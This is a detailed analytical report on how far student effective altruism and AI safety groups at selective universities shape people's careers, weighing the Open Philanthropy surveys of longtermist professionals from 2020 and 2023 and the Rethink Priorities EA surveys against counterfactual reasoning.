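# Evidence on the career impact of university groups at selective schools

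## What the groups do and what counts as career impact

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and act on it. AI safety is research and policy work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Students at many universities run clubs for one or the other, with reading courses, talks, retreats and career advice. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that looks for founders of new clubs, counts AI safety groups at 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. The two kinds of group overlap, since many early AI safety workers came to the subject through effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funded both for years.

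Supporters credit these groups, especially those at a few selective universities, with bringing people into AI safety and longtermist work more broadly. Longtermist work aims to improve the long-run future, and in practice it mostly addresses risks from AI and engineered pandemics. It is hard to establish how many of these people would have entered this work without the groups.

### A year in a group

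Groups begin the year by recruiting. First-year students pick their clubs in early autumn, and *Building a campus EA group in no time* (2026), a guide by a Princeton organiser, recommends advertising hardest then. Newcomers usually join through the introductory fellowship.

An introductory fellowship is a reading course. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, a mentoring scheme for people who run groups, defines it as an eight-week course. Participants work through one to two and a half hours of material on their own and meet weekly in groups of four to eight for a discussion led by someone more experienced. The effective altruism version covers general ideas, such as treating people impartially and giving due weight to how many people a problem affects.

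MIT AI Alignment, an AI safety group, uses much the same format for a narrower subject. According to its *Get Involved*, sections of about ten students meet over dinner with two facilitators, and there is no homework. They discuss where AI development is heading, the evidence that AI systems can end up with goals their developers did not intend, technical remedies, policy and careers. A sister group at Harvard runs a parallel course on policy.

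Course places can be scarce. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026*, written by the university's AI safety group, reports that the group accepted about 58 of 150 applications to its technical course in the autumn. The organisers also use the course to choose which people to spend more time on.

Much of that time goes into one-to-one talks. *One on ones*, a resource for effective altruism organisers, lists their uses as welcoming newcomers, mentoring existing members, and discussing career or donation options. The leaders of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative hold roughly four a week with new people. They think blogs and speakers are not enough to make someone leave a default career path, because everyone arrives with a different view of the world, and organisers learn what it is through private conversation.

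Other events require different levels of commitment. Georgia Tech's group held eight speaker events in 2025–26 and took its more promising members to Washington and to a research conference in Berkeley. The MIT and Harvard groups hold a joint weekend retreat every semester with students, professors and people who work in the field. Yale Effective Altruism takes people who have finished its fellowship on a retreat elsewhere in Connecticut, with guest speakers.

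AI safety groups add technical training. MIT's group gives members a 24-hour office, computing power and weekly research discussions. Between semesters, it co-hosts a bootcamp meant to prepare students to replicate published machine-learning papers. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, which covers the previous year at Georgia Tech, describes student research projects with faculty mentors, a hackathon track on testing language models, and written responses to US government consultations on AI policy. Effective altruism groups do some of this too. Effective Altruism UW–Madison's *Introductory Programs* mentions mentored research projects and career advising, and refers students to a separate AI safety club on the same campus.

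In the last step, organisers recommend members to programmes outside the university and encourage them to apply. These include SPAR, a research mentorship programme that the nonprofit Kairos runs alongside career workshops, and selective research fellowships such as MATS and Astra. Some members go straight to employers. A student who ends up at an AI company may therefore have passed through a reading course, a retreat, a bootcamp and two outside programmes, and the organisers of each can count that student as a success.

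Not every group aims to fill jobs. Matt Reardon, who co-founded a network that funds and mentors effective altruism organisers, wants groups in which members form their own views about what matters. He expects some to then move into high-impact roles, but he does not optimise for this, and he contrasts his approach with groups that act as "recruiting funnels". Bergal and Zabel, who set out Open Philanthropy's programmes for student organisers in 2022, cared a good deal about careers. They wanted AI safety clubs alongside effective altruism ones partly because a person can want to prevent a catastrophe without accepting a particular moral philosophy. Counting careers is a better measure of what they wanted from groups than of what Reardon wants.

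Supporters focused on selective universities because of who studies there. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) chose ten for intensive help, including Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge, reasoning that they produce a high concentration of future leaders, thinkers and philanthropists (*Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, 2024). Reardon adds that students there are still deciding what to commit to. In a comment on CEA's announcement, the head of its university team said that most of the talented people the movement would want are not at these few universities.

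### Careers with the group, minus careers without it

The quantity at issue is a difference:

career impact = careers in the field with the group − careers in the field without it

An organiser with patience can get somewhere near the first number. Nobody observes the second.

In this report, a *career change* means that a person takes up work in the field instead of another career, but sources count different things. Georgia Tech's group counts paid fellowships as well as full-time jobs. CEA set its pilot groups a target of eight or more new people a year "taking significant actions motivated by EA principles", which need not involve a job.

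The Princeton guide notes that many former members got a relevant job years after they graduated. While members are still students, organisers have to rely on interim signs such as attendance, conference applications and internships.

A hypothetical group has existed for eight years, and ten of its former members are now AI safety researchers. Three statements about it sound alike.

An organiser can verify that ten alumni work in the field by spending an afternoon looking up the job titles of people on a membership list. This count doesn't show whether the group influenced those alumni's careers, because it would include a student who arrived at university already committed to AI safety and mostly came for the dinners.

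Suppose somebody writes to all ten and each replies that the group helped. "Ten credit the group" is a stronger claim, because it concerns influence and comes from the researchers themselves. But a researcher can sincerely credit the group for friends, encouragement and a first research project even if they would have taken the same job without it. The same ten may also credit a book, an online course and a summer programme.

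"The group caused ten careers" is true only if none of the ten people would have entered the field without the group. Suppose five would have taken the same jobs at the same time, two would have found the field on their own and started two years later, and three would have become software engineers or lawyers. Seven would then have entered the field anyway, so the group caused three careers and brought two forward. This third statement is therefore false of the group, although the first two are true.

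A group's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public proposals, makes the same distinction. It uses "deadweight" for outcomes that would have occurred without any intervention and "additionality" for those that occur because of it. In the invented group, seven careers are deadweight, though two of them happened earlier than they otherwise would have, and three are additional.

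What members would have done without the group is rarely so definite, so it is often more accurate to think in probabilities. If twenty members each had a 35 per cent chance of entering the field and the group raised it to 50 per cent, we would expect ten of them to enter it instead of seven. The group again accounts for three careers, but no one, including the members, can tell which three.

The subtraction has to cover the whole field, not just the group's members. Bergal and Zabel worried about organisers who misrepresent important ideas and put off promising people. If the invented group put off an eleventh student who would otherwise have become a researcher, there would have been eight careers without the group, and its impact would fall from three to two. A survey of people who work in the field would miss that student.

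*Displacement*, which also involves people outside the group, occurs when a new entrant takes a place that another capable person would have filled. If one of the three additional researchers won the only opening at a small institute and the runner-up went into finance instead, the new researcher's career changed but the field is no larger. It gained only the difference in ability between the two candidates. Adjusting for displacement is familiar in public spending, and the UK government's *Additionality Guide* has a section on it. How much displacement matters for AI safety depends on whether the field is short of jobs or short of people to fill them.

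A *speed-up* is the effect on the two researchers who would have arrived later. The group added two years of work for each, four in all, which is much less than two careers unless those years matter far more than later ones. An organiser at the University of Chicago, commenting on Georgia Tech's 2024–25 account, estimated that giving inexperienced undergraduates a first research project can make them ready for an AI safety organisation about a year sooner, on a path that still takes three years or more. Georgia Tech's organisers doubted this because almost all the undergraduates who came to them wanting to do research already had some exposure to it, so the project might not have been their first research experience. Estimating a speed-up therefore requires estimating what would have happened without the group, just as crediting the group with a whole career does.

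*Attribution* instead divides the credit for one outcome among the influences that contributed to it. If each of the ten researchers gives the group a fifth of the credit, the group's shares add up to two careers. That figure depends on how the credit is divided, and it can be higher or lower than the counterfactual one. Unlike shares of credit, the counterfactual effects of different programmes on one career need not add up to one. If a student would have drifted away had either the group or the summer programme that followed been missing, each has a counterfactual effect of one whole career. Adding up the counterfactual effects of every programme can therefore give more careers than there are people.

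### Kinds of evidence

Evaluators usually estimate what would have happened without a programme by using a comparison group. The UK government's evaluation guide, the *Magenta Book* (2026), describes randomised trials, in which chance decides who takes part, so that evaluators can attribute later differences to the programme. A fellowship with more applicants than places could in principle hold a lottery. Organisers generally prefer to choose the most promising applicants, which is sensible for the group but means that the people they turn away differ from participants from the start. A trial would also need a great many participants if only a few of them ever enter the field, because with a small sample evaluators can easily miss a real effect or find one that isn't there.

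Most of what exists is weaker than that. In the order in which it follows:

- Surveys of people who already work in the field, first Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of longtermist professionals and then later and broader ones, can show how many of them passed through a group and how much credit they give it.
- Groups' own records can show how many members went on to relevant programmes and jobs, which is the "with" number for one group.
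- Comparisons between universities can show whether some places produce more entrants than others. They cannot easily separate the group from the students, and the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* places comparisons between unmatched groups among the weaker designs.
- Estimates of what members would otherwise have done go straight to the "without" number, but when they come from the members themselves they ask people to describe a life they did not lead.
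- Cost models combine such estimates with spending to give a price for each additional career, and the price is only as good as the guesses that go into it.
- Funders' judgements can show what people with access to unpublished data concluded, and whether they were willing to keep paying.

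## The 2020 survey of longtermist professionals

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 217 people what had led them to longtermist or closely related work. Many credited a local or university group, and groups at four universities received about half of the credit given to groups. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder wanted to know which programmes had helped these people so that it could make better grants. Claire Zabel, who led that grantmaking, managed the project.

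### Who took part

People could take the survey only by invitation. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and a few other fields to recommend people who met four conditions:

- They did longtermist work that the funder considered a high priority, or were interested in doing it.
- Their careers seemed likely to do an unusual amount of good.
- They had come to the advisers' notice, or risen a good deal in their estimation, since the middle of 2017.
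- They knew effective altruism well enough, or knew someone in it well enough, that a long and personal questionnaire would not seem strange.

The second condition was loose: as a guideline, an adviser should have been willing to spend a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a $150,000 donation to a favoured organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Zabel then adjusted the list with help from colleagues and a few more advisers. Some advisers worked at organisations that respondents later rated, which the survey team flagged as a possible source of bias.

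Of the 242 people who received an invitation, 217 (about 90 per cent) answered. That is a very high rate for a questionnaire that probably took three hours rather than the promised two, even with a $200 payment. The absence of the other 25 can't have changed the results much, although the team noticed that people on the fringes of its social network seemed less likely to reply.

The advisers' initial choice of whom to list was a bigger filter. People doing excellent work outside the advisers' circles never got an email, and the team expected to have missed many of them. If a well-connected university group introduces its members to the sort of people who advise Open Philanthropy, its alumni are more likely to be sampled than equally good people who came by another route. The survey would then overstate the group's role, and nobody could detect this from the answers alone.

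The word "professionals" also fits some respondents only loosely. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorts respondents by the work they seemed likely to aim for in the medium term, and one large category is "unsure/unclear". Many were young. The team usually expected people in this category to do some kind of longtermist work but could not say which kind, and it doubted that a few would do any. About 39 per cent of respondents held a doctorate or were working towards one. The 217 respondents are therefore a mixture of established researchers, people early in their careers and promising students, and do not represent 217 completed career changes.

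### The delay before anyone noticed them

Open Philanthropy set the 2017 cut-off because it cared most about programmes as they were then running. The cut-off didn't fully achieve this because it was based on when an adviser noticed a person, which the team estimated was two to four years after the person first encountered the ideas. The median respondent had first encountered them in 2015.

Rose thinks that most of the influences in the data date from 2015 to 2018, but admits to having no clean figures on this. A student might join a reading group in 2015, do a summer internship in 2017, impress an adviser in 2018 and fill in the questionnaire in 2020. The survey would then record the reading group as it was five years earlier. A student who joined the same group in 2019 would most likely be missing, because no adviser knew them yet. People who had been prominent for a decade were mostly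 missing too, because their standing had not changed since 2017.

The survey is therefore mainly about effective altruism groups of the mid-2010s. A few respondents mentioned groups with a narrower topic, such as an AI safety reading group. The clubs that now exist at places like MIT and Georgia Tech, with offices, computing power and bootcamps, are a different kind of programme, so applying the 2020 results to them requires extrapolation.

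### Weighting people by the value of their careers

Open Philanthropy thought some respondents' careers would do far more good than others', and it wanted to know whether particular programmes had helped the people it expected to do the most good. It gave each respondent a number called the respondent weight, and two people with a weight of 50 were supposed to represent as much expected good as one person with a weight of 100.

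One adviser reviewed career plans, basic CV information and colleagues' comments, then proposed a weight for each of the 217 people, most of whom the adviser did not know well. Other advisers entered their own weights where they disagreed. The team put all the weights on a common scale and averaged them. Most people's final weights were below 100, and a few were far above it.

The team acknowledged that the weights were guesses and that by publication it would already have changed some of them. It also noted that people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they'd had time to do something impressive, while newcomers got weights closer to the average. Older groups have had more time to produce alumni with long records, so the weighting probably favours them somewhat.

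When the team dropped everyone with a weight of 25 or less, roughly the bottom 30 per cent, its main results hardly changed. This is a weak test of the weighted figures, since those people counted for little in them. Dropping the few people with the largest weights would be a stronger test, because high weights can change results substantially. For example, the AI company OpenAI did much better on the weighted measures than the unweighted ones because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact.

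### Four ways of asking the same question

The team measured influence in four ways, two of them based on open questions and two on a list.

The survey began with open questions about respondents' lives since about age eleven. Respondents first wrote a short account of how they had come to longtermist work. They then listed anything that had increased the good they could be expected to do beyond what was normal for peers of similar ability and background, such as a sibling or university classmate. The instructions told them to answer broadly and not to limit themselves to effective altruism.

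Respondents then chose the four factors that had mattered most. The first measure, *top-four factors*, is the share of all 867 choices credited to a given recipient, such as an organisation. If one respondent wrote "80,000 Hours" (a nonprofit that gives career advice) and another wrote "80k coaching", the team had to decide how much of each choice to credit to the organisation. It sometimes split one choice between two recipients.

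Respondents could write anything, and their answers included a conversation with a named person, medical school, a supportive family and an open mind. Only about 38 per cent of the choices were specific enough for the team to tally, as a person, an organisation, a piece of writing or a place where people meet and talk. Between 45 and 50 per cent of all choices had a clear connection to effective altruism or related ideas.

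The second measure, *free-text mentions*, ignores the ranking and is the share of respondents who mentioned a given item anywhere in the same open answers. It is crude, because a passing remark counts as much as a life-changing event, but it uses many more data points than the first measure.

After that the team showed respondents a list of 34 influences. It contained organisations, books and blogs, and what the team called discussion platforms, meaning online forums and in-person groups. All effective altruism groups, student and otherwise, shared one row. For each influence, respondents said whether it had helped or hindered their positive impact, and the team turned the replies into *impact points*:

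- slightly helped, 1 point; helped, 3; helped a lot, 10
- slightly hindered, −1 point; hindered, −3; hindered a lot, −10

Respondents could use each of the two extreme ratings no more than three times. Anyone who ticked two boxes for the same influence contributed the average, so "slightly hindered" together with "helped" came to (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point. An influence's share of the total is then

share of impact points = sum of (respondent weight × rating) for that influence ÷ the same sum for all influences

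and in the unweighted version every weight is 1.

The choice of 1, 3 and 10 is a matter of judgment. On this scale, ten people whom a group helped slightly count as much as one person whom it helped a lot. Someone who distrusts claims of small effects, because they think people overrate minor episodes in their lives, might prefer a steeper scale.

For the fourth measure, respondents named the three influences that had helped them most, from the list or as write-ins. *Top-three influences* is the share of these choices that each influence received.

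### Where groups rank

On the open questions, nothing did better than local groups. In the weighted results, groups came first on one or both measures, and at worst tied for first with 80,000 Hours. Rose reports that respondents put groups among their top factors far more often than any other item on the list of 34.

Groups dropped to fourth or seventh when the same respondents answered questions with a list a few pages later in the same survey.

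The team could not fully explain the gap. It looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth were inconsistent. These respondents had named one organisation, piece of writing or group among the four most important factors in their lives, but picked a different one over it when they saw the list. A list can bias answers slightly, because people asked whether an organisation helped them may instead answer the easier question of whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of influences they had forgotten, some of which will be real.

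Open Philanthropy's own ranking is the most suspect. It came first or second on the questions that gave respondents a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth on the open-ended ones. The team said readers should mostly ignore its high ranking, because respondents knew who was running the survey and may have credited Open Philanthropy for other items on the list that it had funded. If Open Philanthropy is excluded, groups move up one place on each list-based measure, to third and sixth.

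Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which Open Philanthropy did not run, offers a partial check. It surveyed the wider effective altruism movement and had about ten times as many respondents, who also chose from a list of influences on their ability to do good. Local groups came fourth, behind personal contacts, the 80,000 Hours website and the charity evaluator GiveWell. The two surveys listed different options, so the fourth places are not strictly comparable, but groups held about the same position when a much less selective sample chose from a list.

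Open Philanthropy recommended giving the four measures roughly equal weight, and so placed groups in its top tier, alongside 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. That seems fair. Groups were near the top however the team asked, but the claim that they were *the* top influence depends on preferring the open questions. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since respondents had to come up with those answers themselves, but the open answers also provide limited data. The organisations that came third, fourth and fifth on the unweighted top-four measure were each named by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents.

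The best-performing influences earned about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and no single one was dominant. This also changed the team's view of outreach in general. The team had thought it plausible that a few programmes would be more than a hundred times as important as the rest.

### Which groups earned the credit

Of the 217 respondents, 155 (71 per cent) had interacted with a local group. They mentioned 66 different groups, including city groups such as the one in London, although most of the discussion since has been about university groups.

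To compare them, the team recalculated impact points group by group. Respondents didn't always name the group they had attended. The team could generally work it out from their written answers, but in ten cases it couldn't tell with confidence. In eight cases the team also changed a rating that didn't fit the rest of what the person had written. One respondent had ticked "helped" but told a life story in which the group hardly figured, so the team lowered the rating to "slightly helped". Rose gives these shares:

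| Groups | Share of group points, unweighted | Share of group points, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at top-15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |
| The ten highest-scoring groups of any kind | 63% | 73% |

"Top-15" refers to a list the team made by averaging two world rankings. Harvard's figure combines four groups, only one of which is the main undergraduate club.

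University groups' share of the credit rises from 64 to 76 per cent when responses are weighted by how highly Open Philanthropy valued each respondent's career. University groups therefore got more of their credit from highly valued respondents than city groups did.

In the weighted column, the four famous universities have 53 of the top 15's 61 points, which leaves 8 for the other eleven. University groups outside the top 15 have 76 − 61 = 15 points, nearly twice as many. Without Berkeley, which narrowly missed the top 15 and has 4 of those points, they would still have 11. In the unweighted column, however, the eleven universities have 12 points and the groups outside the top 15 have 8.

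With so few people behind each figure, I would not build a theory on either comparison, and no reader should.

The table shows that the credit was concentrated at four universities, which is a narrower finding than that it went to selective universities in general. Those four had also had groups for longer than many of the others, and respondents were disproportionately graduates of highly ranked universities.

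### A share of a share

In that table, groups at four universities account for about half of the credit that respondents gave to groups for bringing them into longtermist work. All groups together received a small part of the total credit.

No influence on the list earned more than 10 per cent of all impact points, and all effective altruism groups together were one influence. So, in the weighted version,

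four universities' share of all impact points ≤ 53% of 10% = 5.3%

The unweighted ceiling is 44 per cent of 10 per cent, or 4.4 per cent. The weighted ceiling for university groups of every kind is 7.6 per cent. These figures are approximate because the team's group-by-group totals differ slightly from the total for the single row.

The ranking also implies a minimum share for groups. If groups came seventh, the six influences above them together had at most 60 per cent of the points, leaving at least 40 per cent for groups and the 27 influences below. Groups were the largest of those 28, so they had at least the average, about 1.4 per cent. (This ignores the few write-in answers.) On these figures, the four universities' groups earned between just under 1 per cent and about 5 per cent of the weighted total.

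The impact-point total also omits some influences, because it divides credit among the listed influences and a few write-ins, with no row for parents, temperament or a good teacher. The top-four measure allows for them. The team could tally 38 per cent of the 867 choices on that measure, and roughly a tenth of those went to groups and other discussion platforms, including online forums. That is about 4 per cent of all choices, or some 33.

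However, a group can receive a small share of the credit and still have a large effect. Imagine a respondent who heard about 80,000 Hours and a conference at a student group she happened to visit. She gives the group, 80,000 Hours and the conference 10 points each, and five books 3 points each. The group receives 10 of her 45 points, or 22 per cent, although without it she would have become an accountant. Another respondent was already committed to the field when he arrived at university, and the group didn't change his career. He enjoys its company and rates it "helped a lot", so it also receives 10 points from him.

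Impact points are a form of attribution, so they can't distinguish between these two people. Open Philanthropy asked respondents whether something else would have had a similar effect without one of their top factors, but none of the four measures uses the answers. The points also don't account for cost, so a student club with a small budget is ranked on the same scale as an organisation with a large staff.

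### When and how respondents first met the ideas

If groups mostly worked by introducing people to effective altruism, many respondents would probably have first heard of it at university. Their ages at first contact are consistent with this, with a median of 20 and a mean of about 21. But 27 per cent had heard of the ideas by 18, and Rose puts the share who had heard of them by 16 at 9 per cent. At least those 9 per cent cannot have been introduced by a university group.

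The team sorted respondents' accounts of their first contact with effective altruism or neighbouring ideas into categories. The neighbouring ideas included Bostrom's work on extinction risk and the online community devoted to better reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The largest category, with about a quarter of respondents, was personal contact, meaning that a friend, partner or relative played a central part. Another person was involved for 79 of the 217 respondents (36 per cent) if we include cases where someone only recommended a book or website. These introductions came from many different people, and no individual had introduced more than two respondents.

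Some respondents first encountered the ideas through a local or university group, most often by going to an event. Others saw a message on a university mailing list, stopped at a table at an activities fair, or found the group on the university's list of clubs. About 4 per cent of respondents first encountered the ideas in a class, nearly always a university philosophy class, and two people did so in Peter Singer's course at Princeton.

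The "personal contact" who introduces someone to effective altruism may belong to the local group, in which case the group contributed to the introduction. Other people hear about effective altruism from a podcast or blog and only then look for a group. Since groups ranked so high among the things that had mattered most, much of their influence probably came after the first contact, when people who had already heard the argument were deciding whether to act on it.

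Respondents thought they should have heard about longtermist ideas sooner. On average, they gave 16 as the best age to first hear about them, and many explained that knowing the ideas earlier would have led them to choose different subjects at university. Open Philanthropy took this as a real but limited point in favour of outreach to schools. It also warned that people who now hold a view tend to remember their younger selves as more receptive to it than they were. When it asked respondents how to attract more people like them, their advice was too varied to favour any one programme.

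### How far the answers can be trusted

Almost everyone in the sample is a success story, which Rose calls a big limitation. The sample leaves out students who joined a group and lost interest, and those whom a group put off altogether. Among the respondents, who had stayed involved, negative ratings made up less than 10 per cent of the points for nearly every influence, and average satisfaction with the effective altruism community was 7.5 out of 10.

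The team also didn't count how many students had passed through each group, so the survey doesn't show whether Oxford's group earned so many points because it was unusually good at helping its members or because it had a great many members.

The team ran no significance tests and mostly relied on averages and graphs, arguing that the population was tiny and the sample covered much of it. A commenter on Rose's introduction replied that the data had more statistical power than the team supposed, because each person had rated many items. If 200 people rate ten things each, they produce 2,000 ratings, and an analyst can adjust for some people being more generous than others. This is a good point about comparisons between, say, groups and books, which most respondents could rate. It helps much less with comparisons between one group and another, because the 145 people the team could place were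 spread over 66 groups, or about two per group on average. For the top-four measure, the team judged the figures for individual groups too noisy to publish.

Respondents also knew that a major funder would read their answers with their names attached. Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that this survey and a similar one in 2023 were partly meant to evaluate her team's own grants. Respondents who hoped for a grant had a reason to be kind about things Open Philanthropy paid for. Open Philanthropy's own rise from thirteenth or fifteenth place on the open questions to first or second when respondents saw a list suggests that some were. Groups did best on the open questions, where respondents had to think of them unaided, and ranked lower when the list appeared. Politeness to the funder is therefore unlikely to explain the groups' high standing, although people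 who knew the survey's purpose may have had effective altruism in mind from the first page.

A more serious problem is that, as Rose notes, a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said that this was how the group had affected them. A founder cannot have been recruited by a group that did not yet exist. Running one may well have deepened the founder's commitment and taught useful skills, which counts as career impact. But a group has places for only a few organisers each year, so their experience is a poor guide to how it affects the forty people in its reading course. Without separate figures for organisers and ordinary members, it is impossible to tell how much of the 53 per cent comes from each.

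Outsiders cannot check whether the four universities' lead in the weighted results depends on a handful of people with very large weights, because Open Philanthropy limited what it released. It published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, partly because it feared that a public ranking would damage low-scoring organisations more than the evidence justified. It also withheld the names of some groups to protect respondents' anonymity, and shared the respondent weights with only a few people. These choices are understandable for a survey in which people spoke candidly about their employers and friends.

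## Later and broader surveys

Open Philanthropy ran a second survey in 2023. Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's capacity-building team, published the results in 2026. Of 329 respondents, 82 (25 per cent) named a university group among the four influences that had mattered most to their careers, more than named any other influence. Sixty-six (20 per cent) named 80,000 Hours, and 38 (12 per cent) named EA Global or EAGx, the effective altruism movement's conferences.

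The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI, or seemed fairly likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. As in 2020, the funder had chosen them, and some had not yet begun this work.

Other organisations have surveyed people who weren't selected by a funder. Rethink Priorities surveys the whole effective altruism movement, and the programmes that train AI safety researchers survey their applicants and alumni. University groups look less dominant in those results, but none of these organisations asked AI safety researchers in general the question that Open Philanthropy asked.

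### What the 25 per cent measures

Open Philanthropy asked respondents for their top four influences without showing them any options. People could write "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", and some did. Bergal's table sorts the answers into categories that she describes as somewhat subjective. These are its six largest, followed by two AI safety training programmes from further down:

| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share of 329 |
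|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" | 22 | 7% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Bergal does not explain "broad group", which may cover city and national groups.

The lead over 80,000 Hours is only 16 people, so inviting different people could have reversed it. The choice of question also matters. Open Philanthropy used several prompts in 2023, but Bergal gives results only for this one, which closely resembles the open question where groups did best in 2020. Groups ranked lower in 2020 when respondents chose from a list, so they may also have done worse in the unpublished 2023 answers.

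A quarter of respondents is also a much smaller share of all the influences they listed. If everyone gave four answers, and nobody named two university groups, then

university groups' share of all answers = 82 ÷ (4 × 329) = 82 ÷ 1,316 ≈ 6%

Assuming four answers each is reasonable, since the 217 people in the 2020 survey gave 867 answers. The rows of Bergal's full table add up to about 430 mentions, a third of the 1,316. The rest presumably went to partners, temperament, individual mentors and organisations that only a few people named. University groups are the largest item, but the answers are very scattered.

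In 2020 the equivalent figure was about 4 per cent, including city groups and online forums. The increase between the two surveys could easily come from differences in method rather than from groups becoming more important. In 2020 the team sometimes split a choice between two recipients, and it recruited its respondents differently.

The share of respondents who entered the field through a university group could be higher or lower than 25 per cent, and Bergal's table does not report it. The question was about importance, so people who were already committed to AI safety could also name a group. Someone who first heard about AI risk at a group's stall might, years later, use all four answers on other influences, such as a mentor or an internship.

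Bergal also reports that 60 per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. This is good evidence that such programmes, taken together, often play a part in these careers. However, a single mention was enough to be counted, so a respondent who listed a parent, a physics teacher, a novel and one funded conference counts the same as one whose four influences all had grants.

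### How Open Philanthropy found its respondents

Bergal warns that the team recruited respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through capacity-building organisations. Such organisations know their own alumni best, so the sample may again over-represent people who started in student groups. Staff of capacity-building organisations also answered the survey, and people who have made a career of such programmes are likely to think well of them.

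Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of the 329 respondents came through capacity-building organisations and were twice as likely as everyone else to name a university group. About 38 of them would then have named one, compared with about 44 of the other 229, or 19 per cent. Correcting for a bias this strong would lower the headline figure by several points, but groups would remain one of the most common answers. It would probably also lower the figure for 80,000 Hours, which is another capacity-building organisation.

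Bergal also worries about priming, because respondents knew who was asking, and the 2020 survey carried the same risk. Only 14 people named Open Philanthropy, which suggests that few set out to flatter it, but respondents can be primed without intending to flatter anyone. Her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data, but she does not publish the corrected figures.

Finally, she advises against treating the survey as current evidence, because it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. This affects the results for newer programmes such as MATS, a research fellowship. MATS held its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, so very few people could have named it by 2023, and six did.

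### Which universities, and which groups

The 2020 survey attributed about half of the credit for groups to those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. Bergal's table of the 2023 results combines all university groups in a single row, so it does not show whether that concentration continued. The row would be the same if around 40 of the 82 respondents had been thinking of those four universities, as the 2020 pattern would imply, or if only about 20 had.

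The personal accounts that Bergal published alongside the table mention Harvard several times, as well as Oxford, Cambridge and the University of Queensland. She chose the accounts as illustrations and says they are somewhat cherry-picked, so counting the universities in them would be a mistake.

The row also combines effective altruism groups with AI safety groups, which is a serious limitation for anyone deciding which kind to fund now. A club that persuaded someone to give to malaria charities in 2020, and only later to think about AI, would appear in the same row as a club that taught machine learning from the first week.

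### The wider effective altruism movement

In its survey, Rethink Priorities asks people where they first heard of effective altruism, allowing only one answer, and separately asks what was important in getting them involved, allowing any number of answers. Open Philanthropy's top-four question does not separate the two.

Respondents to the *EA Survey 2022* had most often first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact (22.6 per cent), 80,000 Hours (13.5 per cent) or a book, article or blog post (13.1 per cent). Local and university groups had become a more common first source than in earlier years, but weren't among the top three.

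The survey ran again in 2024, with 2,078 respondents. Groups' share of first contacts had grown from about 3 per cent in 2015 to about 8 per cent, though it had been flat for the last few years. Many more people said that a group had been important in getting them involved:

| Source | First heard through it | Important for getting involved | Important, less engaged respondents | Important, highly engaged respondents |
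|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| Personal contact | 17.9% | 45.0% | 26.5% | 60.9% |
| Local or university group | about 8% | 30.6% | 19.0% | 40.5% |

For each person who first heard of effective altruism through a group, nearly four said that a group had been important to their involvement. This ratio is somewhat inflated, because respondents could tick several answers about involvement and ticked 3.7 on average, which raises the count for every source. But the ratio for personal contact is only about two and a half. This fits the 2020 survey of professionals, which suggested that much of a group's influence comes after people have already met the ideas somewhere else.

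An organiser in Estonia thought the 8 per cent might be too low because some respondents had chosen the wrong category. The organiser estimated that more than 80 per cent of that group's members had found effective altruism or become involved through its courses, but someone who saw a course advertised on Facebook might tick "Facebook". Rethink Priorities checked the written comments of people who had ticked something other than a group. Of these people, 36 had used the word "group", but 23 of them did not mean an effective altruism group. Three had been referred to one by a friend, two had seen a group's advertisement, and five had first heard of the ideas elsewhere but started to engage seriously because of a group. On this evidence, some respondents did choose the wrong category, but too few to change the overall finding.

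The same check showed that groups make few of their first introductions through courses. Of the 111 people who chose a group as their first contact and left a comment, nine mentioned a fellowship. In a fuller analysis by Rethink Priorities in 2020, events and freshers' fairs came up more often than fellowships. The introductory fellowship seems to matter mainly for people who have already met the group in another way, such as at a freshers' fair.

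Highly engaged respondents were about twice as likely as the less engaged to call a group important, but part of this difference is circular. Rethink Priorities' scale gives organising a meetup as an example of considerable engagement, and helping to lead a group full-time as an example of the highest level. Organisers are therefore likely to count as highly engaged because of their group, and they are also the people most likely to call a group important. This circularity makes engagement a weaker explanation for why Open Philanthropy's respondents were so keen on groups, even though people who work full-time on AI risk are mostly at the engaged end of the movement.

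The two surveys differ most clearly on 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy's respondents named university groups more often than 80,000 Hours, by 82 to 66. In the survey of the wider movement, nearly twice as many people credited 80,000 Hours as credited a group, and 80,000 Hours was still well ahead among the highly engaged.

Rethink Priorities' recruitment explains a little of this difference. 80,000 Hours had sent 18.5 per cent of respondents to the survey, and without them its share falls from 59.2 to 53.2 per cent. The format probably explains more. Ticking a box for a website is easy, but only four things can be listed as the top influences on one's life, and a year of dinners and arguments with friends is more likely to be one of them than a careers guide. A website can also reach many people who never live near a group. If this is right, groups reach fewer people than 80,000 Hours but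 affect those they reach more deeply. That would reconcile the two surveys, but neither set of published results tests it.

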